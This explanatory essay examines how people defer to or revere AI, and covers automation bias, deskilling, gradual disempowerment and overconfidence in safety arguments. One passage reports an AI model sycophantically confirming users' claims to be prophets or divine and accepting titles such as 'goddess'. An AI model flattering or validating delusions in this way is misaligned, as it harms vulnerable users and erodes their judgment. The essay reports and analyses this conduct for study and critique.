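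Some users who address an AI as a god may be knowingly role-playing. The instructions for rating distorted beliefs told the model to ignore deliberate role play, but those for authority projection contain no such exception. One of the divine names that users gave the AI was Nyarlathotep, a god from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction. A user who writes "In Your eternal chaos, I place my trust" to Nyarlathotep may be deluded, but is more likely enjoying a story.

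Rare behaviour is also hard to count when the model doing the counting makes mistakes. If one conversation in 10,000 contains severe authority projection, and the model finds every case but also wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other conversations, about half of its reports will be wrong. To check the model, Sharma and colleagues compared its ratings with a person's on 50 conversations. Across all the categories, the ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one step of each other 96% of the time. Authority projection was among the easier categories, but one step can be the difference between treating the AI as a mentor and treating it as a god. Fifty conversations are also too few to reveal an error that occurs once in 10,000.

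The method also misses some cases. In a test on other data, the first filter threw out 9% of the conversations with a moderate or severe amplifying factor. People who revere AI but never say so, or who say so only to another company's chatbot, do not appear in the data. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations in the sample, so Claude's users may be unusually practical. An app that sells companionship or spiritual advice could attract very different users.

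### Does deference go with harm?

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that potential harm had become actual harm. Some users adopted a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed, then acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. Others sent a message that Claude had written and came back to say they immediately regretted it. They found signs of actually distorted beliefs in 0.048% of all conversations and of actually distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret a message may never return to say so, and most of those who had adopted false beliefs still held them.

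Among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, signs of actual harm became more common as authority projection became more severe. Of the four amplifying factors, authority projection and emotional attachment were the most strongly linked to these signs. This fits the worry that people who put a machine above themselves stop checking what it tells them. But the causation could run the other way, if people who have already accepted a delusion come to revere the AI that agreed with it. Part of the link may also come from how people write. Effusive users say both that the AI is wise and that it has changed their lives, while reserved users may be just as obedient without showing it in their messages.

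Users often liked these exchanges. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 other interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of approving ratings than average, as did those in which users had actually come to believe something false. Approval fell well below average only where users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, probably because many of them regretted it. The researchers did not report ratings for authority projection in particular, so these results don't establish that people enjoy submitting to AI. They do show that user satisfaction is a poor test of whether advice was safe to follow.

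That could cause trouble if companies train their models to win approval. Developers often steer an assistant's training with a "preference model", which predicts which answers people will like. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts that invited an overbearing answer, generated 32 answers to each, and used a preference model to choose among them. Choosing from more answers made overbearing ones neither much more nor much less common, so on this test, at least, the usual method did not teach an assistant either to dominate its users or to hold back.

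Moderate and severe potential for harm became more common in the rated interactions between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not say why. Users may have grown more trusting, or they may have complained less about simple failures as the models improved, leaving a larger share of personal conversations in the data.

### When the user is the god

In a different group of conversations, users claimed that they themselves were prophets, chosen ones, divine incarnations or, in some cases, God. Claude answered with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "you're not crazy", and did not suggest that they talk to a professional. The users then made larger claims, and Claude responded in the same way.

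This falls under what Sharma and colleagues call reality distortion rather than authority projection, because the user, not the AI, is treated as the supreme authority. Most reality distortion comes from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them. The AI made things up less often than it agreed with what a user already believed.

Yet these users relied on the chatbot, treating each reply as independent confirmation, and some pointed out that other companies' chatbots had agreed. A chatbot's agreement is evidence for a claim only if it would have answered differently had the claim been false. A chatbot that tells every self-declared prophet he is right provides no evidence about any of them, and neither does a second chatbot that does the same.

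The two patterns sometimes occur together. In one group of conversations, users called the AI their guru, and it made declarations about their cosmic missions and accepted titles such as "goddess". These users seem to want a great authority to confirm their own importance. Such cases probably matter more for mental health than for human control of AI, but they show how easily a system built to please users can become an oracle for them, even when nobody designed it to be one.

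### Prayers, Scripture and churches

The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,011 American adults between 7 and 9 August for NPR's *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons* (2026). Of those, 61% had used an AI tool. Among these users, 15% had studied Scripture with AI, 13% had used it to generate prayers and 11% had sought spiritual guidance from it. Nearly seven in ten said they would never seek such guidance from AI.

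Ipsos found that 6% of all adults use AI for spiritual guidance. That is about 60 of the people it questioned, or some 16 million adults if the sample is representative. The figure doesn't measure how many of them obeyed the guidance or thought it came from a god.

The people NPR interviewed used AI in different ways to study religion. Brent Hill, a retired audiologist and conservative Christian, used it as a reference on different Christian views of the end times, then checked its answers against the Bible, which he treats as the authority. He cited a passage in Acts about people who checked the apostle Paul's teaching against Scripture. Charles Niederman, who is 91 and active in his synagogue, used AI to research false messiahs and became more wary of trusting it too much.

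Some people turn to AI for religious guidance without worshipping it. Rudy Vazquez, a construction worker in Florida, asked AI to explain a chapter of Isaiah because his pastors' answers had not satisfied him. Amy Wight, who has practised witchcraft for 30 years, asked Google's Gemini in what order to bless and consecrate a broom before hanging it over a door, and said the answer made her much more confident in the ritual. Vazquez has given AI part of a pastor's job, and if he can't tell a good reading of Isaiah from a bad one, he depends on it much as he would on a pastor. A worshipper can keep the same God and Bible while giving a company's software the authority to interpret them.

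Morgan Shipley, a scholar of new religious movements, asks in Fortune's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming spiritual advisers for millions, data shows* (2026) whether something like a religion is beginning. AI has no creed or congregation, and most users do not regard talking to it as a religious experience. But Shipley says scholars have never agreed on the criteria for a religion, and he proposes studying what people do with AI and how it gains authority. He cites a Pew Research Center finding that about one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under 30, use chatbots for emotional support or advice. His approach would include people like Vazquez, whom a search for worshippers would miss. However, a definition of religion broad enough to cover comfort and advice would also cover newspaper advice columns.

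The same difficulty affects *Prompts and Prayers* (Cheres, Groza and colleagues, 2026). The researchers coined "GPTheology" for the treatment of ChatGPT and similar models as semi-divine oracles. Looking for signs of it, they searched six Reddit forums for phrases such as "worship AI", "Church of AI" and "digital immortality", and collected 2,051 posts and comments. They used a language model to extract 7,857 religious or spiritual statements, which they merged step by step into 29 broad themes, such as AI as a saviour or as the Antichrist.

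The collection is a useful record of how people talk. One user called the Singularity, the moment when AI is supposed to surpass human intelligence, the "Rapture of the Nerds", and another warned of a "Cyborg Theocracy". The first phrase sounds like a joke and the second is a complaint. People often use religious words about technology to mock or condemn it, and some believers regard AI as a false idol. Cheres and colleagues searched for religious language, so they were bound to find some, and finding it doesn't show that the theme arose naturally, as they argue. Their search terms also included "I talk to ChatGPT every day" and "I ask AI for life advice", and they compare a prompt to a prayer and prompt-writing to a ritual. By that standard, nearly everyone who uses a chatbot would count as praying. The study was not designed to show how common devotion is, and it can't be used to estimate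 that.

There has been at least one attempt at an AI church. Anthony Levandowski, a Silicon Valley engineer, founded Way of the Future in 2015, according to Cheres and colleagues. Its stated mission was to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence". It was short-lived and remained marginal. Levandowski's god was a machine that nobody had yet built, so his church is better evidence of an ambition among engineers than of reverence for existing chatbots.

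Most religious AI tools serve existing religions. Believers can consult QuranGPT, Gita GPT or a Catholic "Catechism Bot", and a church in Switzerland has presented an "AI Jesus". Users presumably want the teachings of their own tradition, but they have to trust a model to represent them correctly.

### How many people defer, and how many worship?

No study has measured either share directly, but the data from Claude give a rough upper limit on devotion. Spiritual or divine figures were the fourth most common of the five roles in the 539 conversations. If each conversation had only one role, the fourth most common can account for at most a quarter of them, which is about 135, or one in 11,000 of all the conversations studied.

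The share of conversations in which users address the AI as divine can differ from the share of users who do so. If the average user has 100 conversations a year and each devout user addressed the AI as divine in only one of them, up to 0.9% of users would do so in a year. If they did it in every conversation, the share would be about 0.009%. Both figures include role play and conversations flagged by mistake. These figures suggest that well under 1% of Claude's users are devout, and probably far fewer. There is no estimate for the general public, because Ipsos did not ask people whether they worshipped AI.

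People who defer to AI are more numerous and harder to count. The 539 conversations are about one in 2,800, but they include only users who stated their deference. Sharma and colleagues also found 13,172 conversations, or 0.9% of the sample, with moderate or severe potential for distorted action, in which users handed over decisions or actions that involved their values. Many of these users asked what to do or say at each step and accepted the answer as given. In 7,883 conversations, some of which may also be among the 13,172, users left moral judgments to the AI. Not all of this is deference, since the 13,172 conversations include some in which people had Claude write news articles. Even so, handing over a decision or action was about 24 times as common as calling the AI a superior.

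By the same arithmetic as before, between about 1% of users and a large majority could do this at least once a year, depending on how concentrated the behaviour is. The evidence supports calling a small share of conversations deferential, but it does not yet support a firm figure for the share of people who defer. The 6% of Americans who seek spiritual guidance from AI can't be used as that figure, because some of them check the answers as carefully as Hill does. A better survey would ask people what they did the last time an AI's advice conflicted with their own judgment. Experiments that deliberately give people wrong advice come closer to showing what people do in that situation.

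The 24-to-1 ratio matters more to the argument about control than the number of worshippers does. Most people who let Claude decide what to say to a husband or an employer do not call it "Lord", but they still ask it what to write and then send the answer.

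## How can trusting a machine turn into losing control?

Someone who lets Claude write a message to her husband can still write the next one herself, but a hospital that has stopped checking its triage system may find it much harder to go back. Passive loss of control could happen through a series of ordinary steps, without the machine resisting. The machine is usually right and checking it takes time, so people check less. They then lose the skill to do the work themselves, and with it the ability to recognise the machine's errors. Meanwhile, the institution arranges its staff and budget around the machine until withdrawing it would cost too much. Researchers have tested the early steps in experiments, but the case for the later ones rests on a few field studies, historical cases and argument.

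### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis.

In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested how far people would trust a robot in an emergency. They had 42 volunteers follow an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For others, it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the volunteers followed the robot towards a back exit instead of the marked door they had come in by, even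 when it had performed badly earlier. The volunteers questioned its directions only if it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room with furniture in the way.

The volunteers may have been trusting the university not to endanger them, rather than trusting the robot. But the result suggests that a machine does not always need a good record for people to defer to it. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had stopped trusting a robot that made mistakes.

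People probably defer more to a machine with a good record. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. Real products make far fewer errors, and no patient's health depended on the ratings, so these numbers do not predict what happens in a clinic. In another experiment, the same wrong advice misled doctors about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from a machine, so the weakness is not specific to machines.

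In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish this from using a tool such as a calculator, where people hand over a task but keep their own judgment. In their first experiment, 359 people answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people think it costs ten.

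Participants who worked alone solved 46% of the puzzles. The others could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. This group solved 71% of the puzzles the chatbot got right and 32% of those it got wrong, although they opened the chatbot only about half the time. They were also more confident in their answers, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for those who worked alone.

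When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. That figure overstates how much they deferred to the chatbot, because many people would have given the same tempting answer on their own. The fall from 46% to 32% is better evidence because it compares people who had the chatbot with people who did not.

Shaw and Nave found little sign that a 30-second limit made people more willing to follow wrong advice. Participants followed it in 72% of cases with the limit and 75% without it. Checking advice takes effort, which people may avoid even when they have time. Sánchez suggests that the effort depends on the task. A doctor can check a suspicious spot that software has marked on an image by looking at it, but checking a written diagnosis may take nearly as much reasoning as making one.

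Rare errors are also easier to miss. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A person checking an AI system for errors faces a similar search, which gets harder as the system improves because the errors become rarer.

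### A reviewer with less and less to catch

Suppose the hospital's triage system ranks 10,000 patients a month and gets 95% of them right. A reviewer checks every ranking and catches half of the errors. The vendor then improves the system to 99% accuracy, but the reviewer has grown used to agreeing with it and now catches only one error in twenty. Later, the system's errors change, perhaps because a new virus causes symptoms that were not in the training data, and accuracy falls back to 95%.

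| Stage | System's errors | Errors the reviewer catches | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% accurate, attentive reviewer | 500 | 250 | 250 (2.5%) |
| 99% accurate, inattentive reviewer | 100 | 5 | 95 (0.95%) |
| 95% accurate, inattentive reviewer | 500 | 25 | 475 (4.75%) |

Patients would be right to want this improvement, but the reviewer now corrects five rankings a month instead of 250. If she also mistakenly overrules five of the 9,900 correct rankings, her review doesn't reduce the total number of errors. A manager who looked only at these results could reasonably abolish her job.

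After the virus arrives, the system is as accurate as it was when the hospital bought it, but nearly twice as many errors reach patients. The hospital is worse off than at the start once the system's error rate exceeds about 2.6%.

Errors can also become more harmful or more concentrated without becoming more common. If the 95 that get through each month become three times as harmful, they do more damage than the original 250 did. Or suppose that all 100 of the improved system's errors fall on a group of 200 elderly patients with vague symptoms. The system's overall accuracy would still be 99%, which would hide that it misjudged half of that group. A reviewer used to looking for scattered errors might miss the pattern too.

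The reviewer's decline in this example is an assumption, and it is much steeper than the one Wolfe measured. His volunteers still found 70% of the rare tools. To find out how far vigilance falls in practice, researchers would have to track reviewers' catch rates over months or years as a system improved.

### Does skill fade?

The reviewer might recover if she only needed to pay more attention, but not easily if she had forgotten how to do triage.

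The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to point out possible growths. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that all 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

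The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Zhou notes that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which strongly affects what doctors find. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell too, but not by enough to rule out chance. The result is harder to dismiss because a larger share of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, so doctors should have found more.

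Okumura and colleagues reached a different conclusion at a single centre, where they followed doctors for three years and analysed more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved, even without AI, while weaker ones stayed about the same. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) calls this reassuring but cautions that the research team included developers of the AI system. The study's longer follow-up is an advantage over the Polish study. Both results could be right, since AI might teach some doctors where to look and lead others to stop looking, but neither settles whether doctors in general lose skill.

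Randomised experiments can separate cause from coincidence, though they last only minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems, and some people also had an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set everyone three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others. But the researchers had excluded people who did badly in the first part, and the assistant could help weak participants avoid exclusion. When they fixed this in a second experiment with 585 people, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

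In the second experiment, people who had mostly asked the assistant for answers did worst, at 65%, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have differed in other ways. The AI group also gave up on more problems in both experiments, but the difference in the second could have been due to chance.

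The experiments are closer to a missed chance to practise than to the loss of a skill, since fifteen minutes of fractions can hardly destroy what people learned at school. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, the loss of an existing ability, from "never-skilling", in which AI does the work through which people would have developed the ability. The hospital's older nurses learned triage before the system arrived, so they might recover the skill quickly. Nurses who started afterwards never learned it, and there may be nobody to teach them once the older nurses retire.

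### Mistaking access for understanding

People do not always know when they lack an ability. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth". They asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. After writing out step by step how some of these worked, the participants rated their understanding lower. The illusion was weaker for facts, such as the names of capital cities, perhaps because people can easily tell whether they know a capital. People can see a zip's parts and use it successfully, and they mistake this for knowing how it works.

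The nurses could make the same mistake about triage, because they see sensible rankings all day and can usually think of a reason for each one. A nurse would find out whether she could still rank patients only if she had to do it herself. Shaw and Nave's participants were more confident, which fits this explanation, but they might have trusted the chatbot without feeling that they understood the puzzles.

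Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist, and M. J. Crockett, a psychologist, applied the idea to science in a 2024 article in *Nature*. Scientists who use AI to predict results may think they understand a phenomenon better than they do. They may also believe that they are exploring every plausible hypothesis when their tools can test only some, or that a tool is neutral when it reflects its data and its makers. Messeri and Crockett feared scientific "monocultures", in which researchers produce more but understand less because they all ask questions that suit AI. They argued that this risk exists but did not measure it. Scientists have long favoured questions that suited their instruments, but Messeri and Crockett worry that AI could help to choose the question, analyse the data and review the paper, so that one blind spot would affect every stage.

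Even skilled people may be unable to recognise a machine's errors from the cases they see. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Sánchez reports that when outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw one alert at a time, so they could not judge how the model performed across thousands of patients. The hospitals needed someone to collect and compare the results, which is a different skill from treating sepsis.

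### When going back costs too much

Evidence is scarcest for the last step, in which an institution depends on a machine so heavily that it can no longer stop using it. Breast screening suggests how such dependence might grow. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, mammography with AI support detected about 29% more cancers and reduced the work of reading the images by 44%. These results give screening services a good reason to adopt AI. But if a service used the saving to employ fewer radiologists, it could not quickly return to the old method, because training new ones takes years.

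Britain's Post Office came to depend on ordinary software in this way. In 1999 it began introducing Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system, in its branches. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office trusted the system over the people who ran the branches, and courts convicted more than 900 of them between 1999 and 2015 on Horizon evidence. In 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs could have caused the shortfalls. The Post Office was still using Horizon in 2025, after one attempt to replace it had failed and another had run late. But automation bias was at most part of the cause, because the Post Office had strong legal and financial motives for defending its system.

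None of the cases here shows the whole sequence from reliability to dependence. The colonoscopy centres could still work without AI, and Horizon was never especially reliable. The sequence is plausible because each step makes the next one easier, but an institution can stop at any step if someone notices in time.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extended this reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because these systems depend on people to function. If AI replaces people in enough roles, that dependence disappears, and humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI ever seized power.

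Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on what they want, which gives other companies a reason to supply it. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that does not, so even a reluctant employer may have to do the same. As wages shrink, what ordinary people want has less influence on what companies produce.

Culture depends on people to create ideas and pass them on, so a belief that ruins everyone who holds it tends to spread poorly. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to write more of the stories, provide more of the companionship and choose more of what people see. Harmful ideas could then spread among machines that are not harmed by them.

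Rulers know that the taxpayers, officials and soldiers they depend on can strike or refuse orders as well as vote. If the state's revenue came mainly from AI companies and AI did the work of its officials and police, the government would have less reason to listen to anyone else. Economic, cultural and political changes could reinforce one another. Rich AI companies could lobby the state and pay for media that make the change seem natural, while a government that depended on their taxes would hesitate to restrict them.

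Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in a reply on the forum LessWrong that this kind of failure is not very plausible if developers can align AI systems with their users at little extra cost. In that case, he argued, people could ask their own AI whether they were losing influence and what to do about it. Such advice would be most useful to people who still have something to bargain with. A worker whose AI correctly warns him that his job will disappear may have no way to act on the warning, since his employer's AI serves the employer just as faithfully.

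Another objection is that people can keep power without working. Pensioners do little paid work, but they own property and vote, and politicians court them. Citizens could likewise own shares in AI companies or tax them. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that property and votes are only as secure as the state that enforces them. Oil is a partial test, because it also lets a government collect revenue without much help from its citizens. Many oil-rich states are autocracies, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. This suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive when citizens lose economic bargaining power. But even oil states need human soldiers, and AI might remove that need.

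Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI adoption will be slow. If companies and governments need decades to adapt, people will have many elections in which to object. This weakens the case for a sudden collapse more than the case for a gradual one. Elections help only if voters see the problem and can still fix it without too much harm to themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* contains no experiment that could show how likely a gradual collapse is, and its scenario depends on AI that can do nearly everything people do.

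### Is it irrational to defer?

Deference is often the right choice. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate when people do better by following it than by deciding for themselves, and Linda Zagzebski extended this idea to beliefs in 2012. In an apparent example from medicine, 50 doctors worked through written cases in a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why access helped so little, but the doctors might have done better by relying on GPT-4 more.

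A small calculation shows how strong the case can be. Suppose a patient belongs in either the urgent or the ordinary queue. The system chooses correctly with probability *s* and a nurse with probability *n*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the system is

s(1 − n) ÷ [s(1 − n) + n(1 − s)]

If the system is right 99% of the time and the nurse 80%, the system is right in 96% of their disagreements, so she should usually defer to it even when she feels sure. But if the new virus reduces the system's accuracy to 60% and leaves hers unchanged, she is right in 73% of their disagreements and should overrule it. To choose rationally, she has to know whether the virus has made the system less accurate than she is.

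The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has raised a similar difficulty for theories like Zagzebski's. Someone who sets her own reasons aside whenever an authority speaks has no way to notice that the authority has become unreliable. One reply, which seems right, is that she should defer only while she has good evidence that the authority is reliable. But someone has to keep producing that evidence, and a nurse who always defers doesn't produce any.

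A hospital can therefore be wrong to let all its nurses defer to the system, even if each nurse is right to defer. One nurse's independent judgment adds little to her current patient's care. It mainly helps future patients, because it lets the hospital notice when the system changes. Since no nurse gains much by keeping her judgment in practice, managers have to set aside time and money for it, as they do for fire drills.

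### Which remedies have worked?

Researchers have tried making people think before they accept an AI's advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to choose ingredients that would make meals lower in carbohydrates. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that wants satisfied customers has a reason not to use them.

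Displaying an AI's uncertainty has had more modest results. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with help from an AI. When the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects. This remedy also requires the AI to express doubt when it is likely to be wrong. People would soon ignore a warning that appeared on every answer, and the AI may give no warning when it makes an unfamiliar kind of error.

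Shaw and Nave combined two remedies in their third experiment, paying some participants for each correct answer and telling them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20% in the control group. But they still solved only 46% of the puzzles for which the chatbot was wrong, while people with the same rewards solved 64% of puzzles when they had no chatbot. Immediate feedback is also hard to provide at work. A hospital may not learn for weeks, or ever, that it ranked a patient wrongly.

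Training is the least well tested safeguard. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones, so the course did not make them immune. It may still have helped, but the trial included no untrained doctors for comparison. A persuasive explanation from the AI may also increase trust in a wrong answer.

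All these trials were short, and they addressed checking rather than the loss of skill or an institution's dependence. Airport security uses a method that could help more over the long term. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and lets managers measure how many they catch. The hospital could plant wrong rankings in the same way, though it would need to remove them before they affected a patient. It would then learn that its reviewer had gone from catching half of the errors to catching one in twenty.

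The hospital could also have nurses triage some patients without the system. But if they handled 5% of patients alone and got 10% of those wrong, errors would rise from 95 a month to about 140. Nurses could avoid these extra errors by practising on past cases, as pilots do in flight simulators, but past cases cannot prepare them for a kind of error that the system has not made yet.

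## What do safety researchers mean by hubris, and how can overconfidence be measured?

Overconfidence is being surer of a judgment, an ability or a safeguard than the record warrants. Hubris is overconfidence combined with power, so the error affects others as well as the person who makes it. A nurse who trusts a triage system too much endangers the patients on her shift, but an engineer's misplaced trust in its safeguards endangers patients in every hospital that uses it. The Greek word also implied a victim. In classical Athens, hubris was the crime of humiliating someone else, often for the pleasure of feeling superior.

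Accusing someone of hubris is partly a factual claim, because it implies that they are surer than the evidence allows. Hubris differs from recklessness. A developer who continues a project despite believing it has a 10% chance of ending in disaster may be reckless, but is not overconfident if the chance really is 10%.

### Three ways to be too sure

*The trouble with overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguished three errors that researchers had all been calling overconfidence.

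Overestimation means overrating one's own performance. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks and were allowed to use AI tools on a randomly chosen portion of them. Afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with the tools. The trial shows that skilled people can misjudge even whether a tool speeds up or slows down their own work, though it tested tools from early 2025 and so does not measure how much AI helps programmers now.

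Overplacement means overrating oneself compared with others. Hogarth's impression was that the leaders of AI companies each think the outcome will be better if their own organisation is in control. If the heads of five companies each believe that theirs is the most careful, we can tell without inspecting the companies that at least four of them are wrong.

Overprecision is excessive certainty. Suppose a developer tests a monitor meant to catch an agent's sabotage, and it catches all 50 planted attempts. The developer then claims to be sure that the monitor misses fewer than one attempt in 100. That claim may be true, but 50 tests can't justify so much certainty, because a monitor that missed one attempt in 20 would still pass them all about 8% of the time.

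These errors do not always go together. Moore and Healy report that on difficult tasks, people overestimate their own performance but wrongly believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks they do the opposite. Controlling a frontier model is difficult, so this finding suggests that developers will overrate their safeguards but suspect that a rival's are better. Founders may be an exception, since someone who thought a rival was more careful would have had less reason to start a company. Overprecision appears to be the most persistent of the three errors.

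Calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right, is simple to measure when there are many answers to check. If a person makes 100 statements with 90% confidence, about 90 should be true. If only 70 are, the person is overconfident. This method doesn't work for rare disasters that could happen only once, because nobody can run enough trials. To be 95% sure that a safeguard fails less than once in a thousand attempts, a developer needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. To be equally sure that it fails less than once in a million, the developer needs about three million.

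### Why global risks are hard to judge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, collected the psychological evidence on this problem in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a chapter in a book about global catastrophes. He reasons that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, so if people do destroy it, they will probably do so by mistake. He therefore looked for mistakes that people make predictably.

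One form of overconfidence is to treat past experience as a limit on what can happen. People who live on flood plains tend to assume that no future flood will be much worse than the last one they remember. Dams and levees can make the problem worse, because they stop the small floods that would have reminded people of the danger, and people then build more houses behind them. A safeguard that catches an AI system's minor failures could similarly lead its developers to relax after a long quiet period.

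In anchoring, people start from an arbitrary number and adjust it too little, so the first figure anyone mentions for the risk from AI may influence every later one. In the conjunction fallacy, people judge a detailed story more probable than a more general one that includes it, although adding details can't make a story more probable. The size of a disaster also distorts judgment. Yudkowsky writes that human extinction seems to trigger "a different mode of thinking", in which people who would never hurt a child wonder aloud whether humanity deserves to survive.

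A companion chapter, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, argues that people are particularly prone to think they understand AI when they don't. Nearly everyone has opinions about intelligence, while few people think they can explain how stars evolve.

None of these biases shows that the danger is larger than people think. A film about killer robots makes catastrophe easy to imagine, and the conjunction fallacy can make a detailed account of how an AI might seize power seem too likely, just as it can for a detailed account of how a company will prevent it. Yudkowsky warned readers to find the factual mistake in an argument before diagnosing the person who makes it.

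### When the safety argument is wrong

An expert who has avoided all these biases may still have made an error. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what a reader should believe after an expert report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The figure holds only if the report's argument is sound, and out of a billion arguments that look watertight, many would have a hidden flaw. If *X* means that the catastrophe happens and *A* that the argument is sound, then

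P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The experts have given only P(X|A), the risk if they are right. Suppose their argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The first term of the sum is then just under one in a billion, and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the experts made a mistake.

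With these assumptions about error, the correction matters enormously for tiny risks and hardly at all for large ones:

| Risk according to the argument | Risk after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | just over 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100 |

The first row is close to a real claim. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, started running, some people feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that such an estimate is wrong must be far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰, so a reader learns almost nothing from the difference between 10⁻⁴⁰ and one in a billion.

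One in a thousand is probably not too high a guess for the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and an argument can be badly wrong without being retracted. They group possible flaws into false theories, models that leave out something important, and mistakes in calculation. A safety analysis for an earlier accelerator took about 30 steps to reach a bound of two in a billion a year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the risk it was meant to measure. The argument did have a flaw. It relied on the fact that natural collisions have never destroyed the Earth, but people could not have observed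 anything else, because they would not exist if the Earth had been destroyed. The accelerator had run for five years before anyone published a correction, which found that the risk was still tiny.

When experts calculate that a risk is almost zero, the possibility that they made an error should raise the estimate, because the true risk could be much higher but hardly any lower. For the same reason, possible error should lower an estimate of nearly 100%. With less extreme estimates, an error could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than calculated as that it is higher.

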